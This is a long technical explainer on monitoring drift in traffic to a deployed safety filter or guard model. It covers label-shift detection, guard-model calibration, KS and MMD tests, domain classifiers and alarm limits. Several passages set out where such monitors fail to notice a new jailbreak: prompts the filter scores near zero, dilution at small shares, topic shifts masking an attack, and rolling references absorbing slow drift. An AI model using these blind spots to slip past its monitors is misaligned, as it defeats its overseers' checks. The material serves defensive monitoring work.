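In *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018) imagine a model trained in August, when 0.1% of patients have pneumonia, to recognise the disease in chest X-rays. In January, the model diagnoses it in 5% of patients. Because nobody has altered the model, the X-rays must have changed. The paper identifies when such a change in a classifier's outputs reveals a change in the class proportions.

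Their method, black-box shift detection, compares the classifier's outputs in two samples and treats the classifier itself as a black box. It rests on three assumptions:

- The change is a label shift, so inputs within each class look the same as before.
- Every class in the new data also occurred in the old data.
- The confusion matrix, which records how often each true class receives each predicted class, is invertible.

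Under these assumptions the distribution of predicted classes changes if and only if the class mix does. For a filter with two classes, the proof takes one line. Label shift leaves the catch rate c and the false-positive rate f unchanged, so

new flag rate − old flag rate = (π′ − π)(c − f).

If both classes occur, the confusion matrix is invertible exactly when c and f differ. In that case, the right-hand side is zero only if π′ = π, and solving the equation for π′ gives an estimate of the new harmful share. If c and f are equal, the classifier flags harmful and harmless inputs equally often, so a change in their proportions can't affect the flag rate.

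This works even if the classifier is inaccurate or uncalibrated, but a poor classifier needs more data. A filter with a catch rate of 50% and a false-positive rate of 10% would need about 93,000 inputs per window to detect the rise from 1% to 2%, compared with 3,300 for the example filter.

Lipton and colleagues tested the idea on images of handwritten digits. They split the data into three sets of 20,000, removed some of the fives from two of them, and trained a small neural network on one of the reduced sets. They then used a KS test to compare the network's outputs on the other reduced set with its outputs on the complete set. With half of the fives removed, this test had more power than a kernel two-sample test that compared the images directly. Its power was close to that of a test that used the true labels, and it rose with longer training. Two-sample tests generally lose power as the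 number of dimensions grows, and the classifier reduces each image to a few numbers chosen to separate the classes.

Real traffic may not satisfy the label-shift assumption, although Rabanser and colleagues found that the method often worked without it. A fixed classifier produces the same output distribution whenever the input distribution is the same, so a real change in the output distribution always means that the input distribution changed. However, a higher flag rate doesn't prove that the harmful share rose, because a new group of harmless users could also raise it by writing prompts that the filter wrongly flags.

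Inputs can drift without changing the distribution of outputs, as Lipton and colleagues point out, because different inputs can receive the same output. If users ask fewer questions about recipes and more about tax, and the filter gives both a score near zero, none of the indicators in this section will move. That is an advantage here, because the change is harmless and needs no alarm. But a new kind of harmful prompt that the filter also scores near zero would go undetected too. Monitoring outputs detects only differences that the classifier already recognises, and the harmful prompts it misses are often ones whose distinguishing features it never learned to use.

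### Overconfidence on unfamiliar inputs

When a classifier receives inputs unlike its training data, mean confidence often does not fall and margin density often does not rise. A typical classifier computes a weighted sum of features, z, and converts it to a score with 1/(1 + e^(−z)). A sum of 2 gives a score of 0.88 and a sum of 6 gives 0.998. The size of z reflects how strongly the features favour one class, whether or not the training data contained anything similar, so an unfamiliar input with a few strongly weighted features can receive an extreme score.

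In *Safety Reconstructed*, Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026) revealed test prompts to guard models a tenth at a time. Several models' scores for "unsafe" jumped from low to nearly certain as soon as one suspicious fragment appeared, sometimes in a harmless prompt.

Researchers measure miscalibration with the expected calibration error. They sort predictions into bins by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of predictions. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024) tested nine guard models on 12 benchmarks and found that they tended to be overconfident and were markedly miscalibrated under jailbreak attacks.

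The largest recent calibration errors come from unfamiliar formats. In *UniGuard*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) tested guard models on ordinary prompts and answers, records of AI agents at work, and cases that the model had to judge under a policy supplied with the input. Qwen3Guard-Gen-0.6B, a small guard model, had a calibration error of 2 to 9 percentage points on eight standard tests and 40 to 49 points on the three less familiar benchmarks.

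| Guard model | ATBench (agent records) | PolicyGuardBench (supplied policies) | DynaBench (supplied policies) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-0.6B | 49.2 | 41.4 | 39.5 |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-4B | 35.0 | 37.6 | 15.4 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 38.9 | 32.3 | 41.3 |
| PolicyGuard-4B | 45.0 | 15.2 | 8.2 |

PolicyGuard-4B, a model trained to find policy violations, did much better on the two policy benchmarks than on agent records. Calibration error alone doesn't show whether a model is overconfident or underconfident, but the first figure in the table almost certainly reflects overconfidence. Confidence in a two-class verdict can't be below 50%, so a model would need nearly perfect accuracy to be underconfident by an average of 49 points. PolicyGuard-4B's F1 score on ATBench, which combines precision and catch rate on a scale from 0 to 100, was only 9.8.

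Pham and colleagues reduced the error to between 6 and 10 points on the three benchmarks by training their own model on the same safety cases written in several formats, with a penalty for misplaced confidence. When they replaced the penalty with temperature scaling, a common correction that divides z by a constant fitted on labelled data, the model's errors were 12 to 22 points. They make no claim about entirely new kinds of harm.

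New content in a familiar format seems to cause smaller errors. Lek and colleagues report an average calibration error of 13.8 points for Qwen3Guard and 8.8 for their own model on benchmarks of prompts and answers that they kept out of training. Qwen3Guard was the best of the models they tested at ranking unsafe items above safe ones, so good ranking doesn't guarantee reliable confidence. It also made substantially more errors with over 90% confidence than their model did. Such errors are especially hard to catch by monitoring confidence, because their scores look the same as those of confident correct predictions.

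Suppose the example filter has a mean confidence of 97% and a margin density of 2%. Then 5% of its traffic starts arriving in a format new to the filter, and one in five of these inputs is harmful. The filter passes all the inputs in this format with 99% confidence. Mean confidence rises to 97.1%, margin density falls to 1.9%, and the flag rate falls to 1.37%. Daily misses rise from 500 to nearly 10,500. An alarm set only for falling confidence would not go off, and an alarm set for changes in either direction would have to respond to a tenth of a percentage point.

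Sandoval and Topcu found that the score reveals little about misses of this kind. They trained small models, called probes, to predict when a guard model's verdict was wrong. One version used the guard model's internal state, and another used only its confidence score. On a public dataset of prompts and answers, the internal-state version caught 70% of the harmful items that Llama Guard 3 had passed, and the score-only version caught 22%. For WildGuard, another guard model, the figures were 38% and 6%. The probes learned from labelled examples, which a drift monitor doesn't have, but the comparison shows that much of the information about these misses was in the internal state and missing from the score.

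## Two-sample tests on embeddings

An embedding keeps information that a score discards. It also makes text and images easier to compare, because neither has a fixed set of columns whose values can be binned. Two prompts for the same task can share almost no words, and shifting a photograph one pixel to the left changes nearly every pixel value. A neural network called an encoder turns each input into an embedding, which is a vector of fixed length, often 768 numbers for a text model. Inputs with similar content usually get similar vectors, so a two-sample test can compare the vectors in the reference window with those in the current window.

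The test result describes the whole window. *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (2026) distinguishes this window-level detection from sample-level detection, which gives each input an anomaly score. A window can drift without containing any strange inputs, for example when ordinary Portuguese prompts become more common, but a few very strange inputs may barely change the window's distribution.

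### Choosing an embedding

The embedding can come from the classifier's last hidden layer or from an independent encoder trained on general text. Using the classifier's layer takes almost no extra compute, since the classifier already calculates it, and the layer emphasises features that matter for the prediction. *Task-Sensitive Concept Drift Detector with Constraint Embedding* (Castellani and Schmitt, 2021) uses class labels to train an embedding, then monitors it without labels. The paper reports that this method detected drift that hurt classification without flagging drift that didn't.

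However, embeddings from the classifier's own layer, like its score, may lack the features that distinguish a new jailbreak. An independent encoder is more likely to retain them. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (2026) recommends looking for shifts in embedding space when the operator knows little about what kind of shift to expect. This approach raises more alarms about harmless changes of subject.

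An operator can run the same two-sample test on the classifier's own embeddings and on embeddings from an independent model. If only the independent model's embeddings change, the new traffic probably differs in ways that the classifier ignores, and somebody has to read the prompts to see whether the difference matters.

### A KS test on each dimension

The simplest test treats the embedding as K separate variables. The monitor runs a KS test on each dimension to get a p-value, the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if nothing has changed. It raises an alarm if the smallest of the K p-values is below α/K, where α is the false-alarm rate that the operator accepts. Dividing α by K is the Bonferroni correction, which keeps the overall false-alarm rate at or below α however the dimensions depend on one another.

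With 768 dimensions and α = 5%, the test reports drift only if the smallest p-value is below 0.05/768, or about 0.000065. For windows of 1,000 inputs, this raises the gap required between the two cumulative distributions from 6.1 to 10.2 percentage points. Detecting a gap of a given size takes about 2.8 times as many inputs as it would with a single dimension.

A separate KS test on each dimension, like a separate PSI for each feature, cannot detect a change that affects only how dimensions combine. In *Beyond Marginal Monitoring*, Pullu, Arslan and colleagues (2026) used artificial data streams in which the features kept their distributions and only the link between features and class changed. They included the class as an extra column, so testing the columns together could reveal the change. The KS test missed it in every stream from two of the five families. MMD and tests on random projections,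 which mix the columns before comparing them, detected it in all five.

One badly chosen dimension can also make the test raise false alarms. On a table of 137.5 million rows from the online retailer Trendyol, the KS test raised an alarm at every position, with or without drift. Pullu and colleagues trace this to identifier columns, whose values differed between the reference rows and later rows for reasons unrelated to drift.

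### Maximum mean discrepancy

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares whole vectors. If two windows come from the same distribution, an input should on average be as similar to inputs in the other window as to inputs in its own. MMD measures how far this fails. A common measure of similarity is the Gaussian kernel,

k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖² / 2σ²),

which equals 1 for identical vectors and falls towards 0 as the distance between them grows. The bandwidth σ sets how quickly it falls. For m reference vectors xᵢ and n current vectors yⱼ, the unbiased estimate is

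MMD² = [1/(m(m − 1))] Σᵢ Σⱼ≠ᵢ k(xᵢ, xⱼ) + [1/(n(n − 1))] Σᵢ Σⱼ≠ᵢ k(yᵢ, yⱼ) − [2/(mn)] Σᵢ Σⱼ k(xᵢ, yⱼ).

The squared maximum mean discrepancy is the average similarity within the reference window, plus the average similarity within the current window, minus twice the average similarity between the two windows. For example, the two windows could contain the one-dimensional samples {0, 0.5} and {2, 2.5}, with σ = 1.

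| Pair | Windows | Distance | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0.5 | Both reference | 0.5 | 0.8825 |
| 2 and 2.5 | Both current | 0.5 | 0.8825 |
| 0 and 2 | One from each | 2 | 0.1353 |
| 0 and 2.5 | One from each | 2.5 | 0.0439 |
| 0.5 and 2 | One from each | 1.5 | 0.3247 |
| 0.5 and 2.5 | One from each | 2 | 0.1353 |

The four similarities between the windows average 0.1598, so

MMD² = 0.8825 + 0.8825 − 2 × 0.1598 ≈ 1.45.

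The true value of MMD² with this kernel can't exceed 2, so 1.45 is large. Conventions for σ vary. Rabanser and colleagues use exp(−‖x − y‖²/σ), which would give 1.49 here, so an operator should check the formula before copying a bandwidth from one program to another.

A permutation test checks whether chance could explain the result. The monitor pools the two windows, then repeatedly shuffles the inputs, splits them into groups of the original sizes and recomputes MMD². The p-value is the share of splits, counting the original, that give a value at least as large as the original. Our four numbers can be split in only six ways, which give 1.45 twice, −0.65 twice and −0.80 twice (an unbiased estimate can be negative). The p-value is therefore 2/6, or 33%, even though the samples are far apart. Windows of equal size need at least four inputs each before this p-value can fall below 5%.

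MMD² depends strongly on the bandwidth σ. In the example, it drops to 0.000007 with σ = 0.1, because even neighbouring points count as completely different, and to 0.0004 with σ = 100, because all points count as nearly identical. The usual rule sets σ to the median distance between points in the pooled sample, here 1.75, which gives 0.87. *Latent Two-Sample Testing for Fair Autonomous Vehicle Road Evaluation* (2026) takes the median on a subsample to save time. The median is a sensible default, but in a window of mixed prompts it reflects the typical distance between unrelated requests, which may be too coarse to detect a difference in wording within one subject.

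MMD is also slow on large windows because it compares every pair of inputs. Two windows of 1,000 inputs contain about two million pairs, and two windows of 100,000 contain 20 billion. Pullu and colleagues avoid this with random Fourier features, which turn each input into a few hundred numbers so that the dot product of two inputs' numbers approximates the kernel. The monitor then compares only the averages of these numbers in the two windows. Their method took a median of 2.7 seconds to process a section of the Trendyol table with about 2.75 million rows, compared with 36 seconds for exact MMD on samples of 3,000. Part of this speedup came from using a fixed alarm limit instead of shuffles.

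Faster computation doesn't solve the problem of dilution. As with PSI, the true value depends on the square of the share ε that comes from a new source:

MMD²(reference, current) = ε² × MMD²(reference, new source).

A new source that makes up 1% of traffic therefore produces a true MMD² below 0.0002, however unusual its prompts are. Random variation in MMD² is roughly inversely proportional to window size, so detecting a source with half that share of traffic takes about four times as many inputs and sixteen times as many pairwise comparisons.

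In the Trendyol experiment, Pullu and colleagues added an artificial label to the table and changed how it depended on the features. When the change reversed between 5% and 10% of labels over the course of a scenario, the fast version of MMD detected 80.4% of the drifted sections, with false alarms on 3.2% of the others. When it reversed fewer than 0.6% of labels, the test was unreliable. The test used the artificial label as well as the features. The features never changed, so a monitor of inputs alone would have had no drift to detect in either case.

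### A domain classifier

The operator can also train a second classifier to tell old traffic from new. This domain classifier has nothing to do with harm, and its training labels are free, because the operator knows which window each input came from. The test has four steps:

1. Label every reference input 0 and every current input 1.
2. Split each window in half at random.
3. Train the domain classifier on one half of each window.
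4. Measure its accuracy on the other halves.

If the inputs haven't drifted, the accuracy should be about 50%. With 1,000 held-out inputs, a binomial test at the 5% level raises an alarm if accuracy is above about 53%. *Latent Two-Sample Testing for Fair Autonomous Vehicle Road Evaluation* computes its p-value by shuffling the labels instead.

When new traffic is a small part of the window, the domain classifier's probabilities can contain strong evidence of drift that its accuracy barely reflects. If 1% of current inputs come from a new source and the classifier recognises all of them, it still has to guess on everything else, so its expected accuracy is only 50.5%. An accuracy of 50.5% is significant at the 5% level only with about 38,000 held-out inputs. But suppose the classifier gives a high probability of being current to ten of 1,000 current inputs and none of 1,000 reference inputs.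 Without drift, the chance of such an uneven split would be only about one in 500.

*A unified framework for dataset shift diagnostics* (Maia Polo, Izbicki and colleagues, 2022) uses the domain classifier's probabilities to estimate the size of a shift. If the two windows contain equally many inputs, an input with a 90% probability of being current is about nine times as common in current traffic as in reference traffic. The method averages the logarithm of this ratio over the held-out current inputs to estimate the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the windows.

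After an alarm, the operator can also use the probabilities to choose which inputs to read. The operator sorts the held-out current inputs by their probability of being new and reads the top of the list, preferably beside the reference inputs that the domain classifier scores as most typical of old traffic. Rabanser and colleagues found this useful when their tests unexpectedly detected a shift between the original training and test sets of MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Many of the images at the top of the list were sixes. The sixes in the training set leaned slightly to the right, while those in the test set were more open and centred. The difference was real but did not harm the digit classifier.

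When the inputs are prompts, the top of the list may be fifty versions of the same request, so it helps to group near-duplicates and read a few from each group. These inputs are also worth labelling, but they are not a random sample, so their error rate doesn't estimate the error rate on all traffic.

### The loss of power in high dimensions

Kernel tests such as MMD lose power in high dimensions because variation in the dimensions that haven't shifted adds noise to the distances between inputs. Suppose an embedding has 768 independent, normally distributed dimensions, each with a standard deviation of 1. The squared distance between two random inputs averages 1,536, with a standard deviation of 78. If one dimension then shifts by a full standard deviation, the average squared distance between old and new inputs rises by only 1. In an embedding with a single dimension, the same shift would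 raise the average from 2 to 3.

Neither MMD nor KS testing is always better, because their sensitivity depends on how the change is spread across the embedding dimensions. For the shift in a single dimension, MMD with the median bandwidth needs about 130 inputs per window to reach its 5% limit, and KS tests with the Bonferroni correction need about 70. If instead every dimension shifts by a tenth of a standard deviation, MMD needs only about 20 inputs, because it adds up the small changes, while the KS tests need a few hundred. These figures are only a guide, since real embedding dimensions are correlated.

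Reducing the number of dimensions before testing removes some of the noise. Under the same assumptions, the number of inputs MMD needs grows with the square root of the number of dimensions. Cutting 768 dimensions to 32 therefore reduces it by a factor of about five, provided the change survives the cut. There are several common ways to make it:

- Principal component analysis (PCA) keeps the directions in which the reference data vary most.
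- A random projection combines the dimensions with random weights, which is faster but may weaken the signal.
- An autoencoder is a neural network with a narrow middle layer, trained to reconstruct its input from that layer. The monitor uses the middle layer as the reduced vector.

PCA is risky for a safety filter because it first discards the directions in which old traffic varied least, and a new kind of attack may differ from old traffic in one of those directions.

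### The founding comparison

Rabanser and colleagues presented the first broad comparison of these methods at the NeurIPS conference in 2019. Using MNIST and CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, they simulated ten kinds of shift, including image noise, rotation, adversarial changes to pixels and the removal of part of one class. Most of the shifts affected 10%, 50% or 100% of the eligible images. The researchers then tested samples of 10 to 10,000 images at the 5% significance level and recorded how often each method detected the shift.

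| Method | 10 images | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax outputs, KS tests | 0.19 | 0.47 | 0.70 | 0.79 |
| Untrained autoencoder, KS tests | 0.12 | 0.33 | 0.56 | 0.77 |
| Raw pixels, KS tests | 0.03 | 0.36 | 0.54 | 0.72 |
| Untrained autoencoder, MMD | 0.20 | 0.43 | 0.61 | not run |
| Raw pixels, MMD | 0.14 | 0.28 | 0.55 | not run |
| Domain classifier | 0.01 | 0.21 | 0.51 | 0.67 |

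KS tests on the image classifier's softmax outputs, the probabilities it gives to its ten classes, did best overall. Rabanser and colleagues were surprised that separate tests on each dimension did about as well as MMD despite the Bonferroni correction. The domain classifier, a large network that had to learn from half the available sample, did badly with few images. A simple model trained on ready-made embeddings would probably need fewer examples.

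These figures, including the 0.79, are averages over very different shifts, and detection rates varied widely among them. With 10,000 images, the softmax method detected the strongest noise every time but the weakest only 10% of the time. The removal of part of one class was also hard to detect, with rates of 0.07 at 100 images and 0.70 at 10,000. Averaged over the kinds of shift, the detection rate at 100 images was 0.25 when the shift affected 10% of images and 0.64 when it affected all of them. At 10,000 images, the rates were 0.66 and 0.86. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that outlier detection, which scores inputs one at a time, may be better suited to shifts that affect only 10% of images.

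The success of softmax outputs on images doesn't fully carry over to a prompt filter. A ten-class classifier provides ten probabilities to compare, but a two-class filter provides only one score, so the test becomes an ordinary KS test on scores. The filter's embedding is closer than its score to the rich representation that worked well on images. Rabanser and colleagues left testing on language data to future work.

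### Later methods

Pullu and colleagues repeated the original experiments with KS tests on raw pixels, KS tests on random projections, and MMD, and got similar results. Their detection rates differed from the published ones by 0.03 to 0.05 on average, though one result for random projections differed by 0.14. They didn't repeat the experiments with softmax outputs or the domain classifier.

Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan (2023), in *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift*, try to detect only changes that could hurt the classifier. They train new versions of it to agree with the original on old data and disagree as much as possible on the new inputs. If the new inputs resemble the old ones, the new versions can rarely disagree on them without also disagreeing on the old data. A high rate of disagreement therefore suggests that the training data no longer determine the right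 label. The method outperformed earlier ones with as few as ten new inputs, but it needs the labelled training data and a round of training for each test.

Other methods train a model to make the comparison. *Online Drift Detection with Maximum Concept Discrepancy* (2024) trains a network to summarise all the inputs from a short period in one vector, and compares consecutive periods. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* uses no fixed boundary between old and new traffic. In its simplest version, it tries every possible split of the stream and picks the one with the largest difference between the average embeddings before and after, weighted by the number of inputs on each side. It then trains a logistic regression to separate the two parts.

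DriftLens, a system that Greco, Vacchetti and colleagues (2025) describe in *Unsupervised Concept Drift Detection From Deep Learning Representations in Real-Time*, is designed for speed. It takes embeddings from the classifier's last layers and reduces them with PCA, usually to 150 dimensions. It then summarises each window by its mean vector μ and its covariance matrix Σ, which records how the dimensions vary together. The drift indicator is the Fréchet distance between these summaries:

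‖μ_ref − μ_cur‖² + Tr(Σ_ref + Σ_cur − 2(Σ_ref Σ_cur)^½).

Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. In one dimension, the formula is the squared difference between the means plus the squared difference between the standard deviations. Because the monitor computes the reference summary in advance, a large reference window adds almost nothing to the running time.

To set its alarm limit, DriftLens draws 10,000 random windows from held-out data without drift, discards the largest 1% of the distances and uses the largest remaining distance as the limit. It also computes a separate distance for each predicted class, which helps the operator see which classes the new inputs are being assigned to.

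Greco and colleagues compared DriftLens with MMD, KS and two other tests in 17 experiments on text, images and speech. In one, they trained a news classifier on world, business and sports articles, then added articles on science and technology to its inputs. They scored each method by the harmonic mean of its accuracy on windows without drift and its accuracy on windows with 5% to 20% drifted inputs, so a method that always raised an alarm would score zero. DriftLens did best in 15 of the 17 experiments. Its average score was 0.82 on the larger datasets and 0.92 on the smaller ones, against 0.57 and 0.69 for the best of the other methods. It took at most 0.2 seconds per window and was at least five times as fast as the others.

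It can also group the inputs in a drifted window into clusters and show those nearest the centre of each. In an experiment with landscape photographs, this revealed a cluster of sea images that the classifier had labelled as glaciers.

These results are promising, but the conditions were much easier than a prompt filter's. The smallest drifted share was 5%, five times the harmful share of the example filter's traffic. The windows also contained roughly equal numbers from each class, and Greco and colleagues leave unbalanced data to future work. Balance matters for the separate class distances, which used 75 dimensions in most experiments and so required at least 75 inputs in each predicted class. At a flag rate of 1.445%, the example filter needs a window of about 5,200 inputs to collect 75 flagged ones, and a good estimate would take many more. DriftLens compares only means and covariances,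 so it can also miss a change that leaves both the same.

### Changes of topic, language and encoder

Changes in topic and language usually cause the largest shifts in text embeddings. Greco and colleagues give the examples of a pandemic that suddenly fills social media with a new subject and an election that changes what people discuss for a few months. Either could set off a drift alarm without affecting a safety filter's accuracy.

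Such changes can also hide a smaller, more important one. Suppose 10% of the filter's traffic moves to a new topic in the same week that a new jailbreak reaches 1% of traffic. If both sets of prompts are equally far from the old traffic, the topic contributes 100 times as much to MMD² as the jailbreak, because MMD² grows with the square of the share. An operator who reads a few prompts, finds the new topic and closes the alarm will probably miss the jailbreak.

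The operator can reduce this problem by testing each language separately, or by drawing the reference sample so that it has the same mix of languages as the current window. The same approach works for broad topics. Each extra division leaves fewer inputs per test and adds another chance of a false alarm, so it makes sense to divide traffic only by differences that are large and well understood.

A test can also raise an alarm when the traffic hasn't changed. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) points out that a detected shift may come from the population or from a fault in the software that prepares the model's inputs. With embeddings, the obvious risk is a new encoder version. Two versions can map the same prompt to entirely different vectors, even if both place similar prompts together equally well. A test that compares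 reference vectors from one version with current vectors from another will almost certainly raise an alarm.

The encoder must therefore stay fixed for as long as the operator uses the reference window, and so must the steps before it, such as how the software splits text into tokens and where it cuts off long prompts. If the embedding comes from the classifier's own layer, every retraining changes it. Greco and colleagues recompute both the reference summary and the alarm limits after retraining. An operator who has kept the original reference prompts can run them through the new encoder, but one who kept only the vectors has to collect a new reference window. (An encoder update can also lower the accuracy of a classifier that takes its embeddings as input.)

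When another company hosts the encoder, the operator can catch unannounced changes by storing a few hundred prompts with their vectors and embedding the same prompts again every day. If the new vectors differ from the stored ones by more than rounding error, the encoder or its preprocessing has changed, and the drift test should stop until the reference and current vectors come from the same version.

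## Reference windows and alarm limits for live traffic

The tests described so far compare two windows once. A monitor repeats the comparison every hour or day while the classifier is in service, and live traffic changes constantly for harmless reasons. The operator has to decide which traffic counts as normal and how large a difference should raise an alarm.

### Choosing the reference

The reference window can come from training data, validation data or live traffic. Training data are usually a poor choice because they contain a far higher proportion of harmful examples than live traffic does. If half of the training prompts are harmful and 1% of live prompts are, the two score distributions can differ by up to 49 percentage points on the first day. Classifiers also tend to give more extreme scores to prompts they were trained on.

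Validation data are worth comparing with live traffic once, at launch. The operator used these data to measure the filter's error rates and set its decision threshold, so a large difference means that the error rates and threshold may never have been right for live traffic. Validation data that developers assembled from public datasets make a bad permanent reference, because the alarm would stay on once it started.

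That leaves live traffic from a period that the operator accepts as normal. Leong found that too narrow a reference can cause many false alarms. When he set a KS monitor's alarm limit using harmless prompts from a single dataset, the false-alarm rate was 4.3% on that dataset but 23.4% on harmless prompts from five sources, including code, creative writing and long conversations. Creative writing was the main cause of the increase. Recalibrating the limit on representative traffic lowered the rate to 2.6%. The experiment covered one classifier and 3,768 prompts. Real traffic is probably harder to monitor, because Leong first removed every prompt that the classifier scored above 0.5.

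Somebody should label a random sample from the reference period before accepting that period as the reference. If a jailbreak is already common during it, the monitor will count that jailbreak as normal from then on.

The reference should also be much larger than the current window. With n reference inputs and m current ones, the sampling noise is proportional to √(1/n + 1/m). A reference the same size as the current window gives 41% more noise than an infinitely large one, while a reference ten times the size of the current window gives 5% more. In one of Leong's experiments, where reworded harmful prompts rose to 30% of the stream, a KS monitor detected 4 of 10 such changes with 100 reference scores and all 10 with 500.

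### Frozen and rolling references

A frozen reference stays the same until the operator replaces it. A rolling reference moves forward with the traffic, for example by always using the previous day's data. If an indicator drifts steadily by r per day, a rolling reference that lags by L days shows a difference of only rL, however long the drift continues.

Suppose a new jailbreak spreads slowly and lowers the example filter's catch rate by 0.1 percentage points a day. With 1% of traffic harmful, the flag rate falls by 0.001 points a day. The smallest change that a comparison of two consecutive days can detect is about 0.033 points, so a rolling reference misses the decline even after a year, when the catch rate has fallen from 95% to 58.5%. Against a frozen reference, the fall in the flag rate reaches 0.033 points after 33 days.

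A frozen reference has the opposite problem, because harmless drift also accumulates. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (Solozobov, 2026) monitored 1.37 million loans over 11 years against a frozen reference. In the later years, natural drift alone pushed the combined severity score to its maximum, so the score could no longer reveal further problems. The underlying PSI values still responded when Solozobov injected extra changes.

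Leong recommends a rolling reference for long deployments, though he reports no comparison of rolling and frozen references under gradual harmless drift. For a safety filter, running both seems better, because a rolling reference detects sudden changes but can absorb slow drift, which a frozen reference detects. The operator should replace the frozen reference only after labelling a sample of the newer traffic, and should keep the old one, since a series of small replacements can also absorb slow drift.

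### Window length, cycles and sessions

Longer windows detect smaller changes but take longer to fill. The table shows the smallest change in the example filter's flag rate that is significant at the 5% level for two windows of equal length. The last column gives the fall in the catch rate that would cause such a change by itself.

| Window | Inputs | Change in flag rate, percentage points | Fall in catch rate, percentage points |
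|---|---|---|---|
| One hour | 41,667 | 0.16 | 16 |
| One day | 1,000,000 | 0.033 | 3.3 |
| One week | 7,000,000 | 0.0125 | 1.25 |

A large sudden change shows up faster in a short window, because new traffic fills it sooner. When Leong doubled his window from 100 to 200 scores, the average delay rose from about 40 inputs to 46, though the monitor gave slightly fewer false alarms. An operator can run an hourly and a weekly window side by side, but the second window can raise false alarms of its own.

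These figures don't account for changes in traffic over the day. Suppose the flag rate is normally 1.2% at night and 1.6% in the afternoon, because different people use the service. The difference is about five times the sampling noise of an hourly comparison, so a monitor that compares night with afternoon will raise an alarm every day. Comparing each hour with the same hour in previous weeks removes both the daily and the weekly cycle. This requires several weeks of reference traffic, since each week has only one Tuesday at 3 p.m. Public holidays will still look unusual. A week-long window also removes both cycles, because every week contains the same mix of hours and days.

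Inputs from one user or session also tend to resemble one another, so they carry less information than the same number of independent inputs. If each session contains m inputs and any two of them have correlation ρ, the variance of an average grows by the factor

1 + (m − 1)ρ.

With ten prompts per session and a correlation of 0.3, the factor is 3.7, and 10,000 prompts are equivalent to about 2,700 independent ones. If the operator ignores this and sets a 5% limit, the test will give false alarms about 31% of the time. The operator can keep one random prompt from each session, as Leong suggests for highly correlated traffic, or keep all the prompts and set the limit by a method that preserves whole sessions. Under either approach, one automated account sending thousands of near-identical requests can dominate a window unless the operator also caps inputs per account.

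### Testing every day

A test run daily at the 5% level gives a false alarm on one drift-free day in twenty, or 0.05 × 365 ≈ 18 a year for each indicator. If the days are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in the first 30 days is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or 79%. An operator with five indicators would investigate about 90 false alarms a year and would probably stop taking alarms seriously.

The simplest remedy is to use a stricter significance level for each test. For the KS test with 10,000 inputs in each window, the limits are as follows:

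| False alarms the operator accepts | Level of each daily test | KS limit, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| About 18 a year | 5% | 1.9 |
| One a year | 0.27% | 2.6 |
| A 5% chance of any in a year | 0.014% | 3.1 |

The strictest limit is only about 60% higher than the usual one, but the operator needs about 2.6 times as many inputs to bring it back down to 1.9 points.

Daily tests against one frozen reference aren't independent. If the reference happened to contain unusually few long prompts, every later day will seem to contain too many, and false alarms will come in runs. Tests on sliding windows are even more strongly correlated because the windows overlap. This correlation can make the table's limits stricter than necessary, and simulation gives more accurate ones.

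Stricter levels also don't prevent alarms about real changes that are too small to matter. Solozobov cites a study of deployed supply-chain models by Eck and colleagues, in which every KS test was highly significant but none of the changes was operationally meaningful.

### Limits from drift-free streams

The operator can set the limit by running the whole monitor on traffic that is known, or at least assumed, to be free of drift:

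1. Build B streams from accepted traffic, each as long as the period over which false alarms should be rare.
2. Run the monitor on each stream and record the largest value that the drift indicator reaches.
3. Set the limit h at the (1 − a) quantile of these B maxima, where a is the acceptable chance of any false alarm during the period.

In symbols, if T_b(t) is the indicator at time t in stream b,

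h = (1 − a) quantile of { max over t of T_b(t), for b = 1, …, B }.

The simulation includes the overlap between windows, so the limit accounts for it. The limit accounts for sessions and cycles only if the simulated streams preserve them, so the operator should resample whole sessions, or whole days matched by day of the week, instead of shuffling individual prompts.

Alarm limits are imprecise when they are estimated from few streams. Leong used 50 streams and took the 97th percentile of their maxima, so each limit depended on two or three extreme values. If the limit equals the second-largest of 50 maxima, the true false-alarm rate could easily be from 0.7% to 9%. His measured rates for four classifiers ranged from 2.0% to 9.5%, though he didn't test whether noise in the limits explains the spread. With 1,000 streams, the true rate would most likely lie between 2% and 4%.

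A constant limit can also make false alarms more likely at some times than at others. *Sequential Multivariate Change Detection with Calibrated and Memoryless False Detection Rates* (Cobb, Van Looveren and Klaise, 2021) uses simulation to set a separate limit for each time step, which keeps the false-alarm rate constant. If that rate is p per step, the average time to a false alarm is 1/p steps, and an alarm on day 3 is as credible as one on day 300. The paper also shows that limits based on large-sample formulas can produce an average time far from the intended one. For MMD, its method reduces the computation per step from quadratic to linear in the number of reference inputs.

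### The cumulative sum

A separate test on each day discards evidence from earlier days. Ten slightly low flag rates in a row are much stronger evidence than one, even if none of them is significant. The cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which E. S. Page published in 1954, adds them up. To detect a fall in the flag rate, the monitor computes

z_t = (μ − x_t)/σ,

S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + z_t − k),

and raises an alarm when S_t exceeds h. Here x_t is the flag rate on day t, μ is its normal value and σ its normal day-to-day standard deviation. The allowance k, usually half the shift that the operator wants to detect, makes the sum fall back towards zero on ordinary days. A second sum with the opposite sign detects a rise.

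Suppose the example filter's daily flag rate has a standard deviation of 0.06 percentage points. The launch in Brazil lowers the rate by one standard deviation, from 1.445% to about 1.385%. Here is an invented run of days with k = 0.5 and h = 5.

| Day after the launch | Flag rate | z | Cumulative sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.40% | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 1.37% | 1.25 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 1.43% | 0.25 | 0.75 |
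| 4 | 1.36% | 1.42 | 1.67 |
| 5 | 1.39% | 0.92 | 2.08 |
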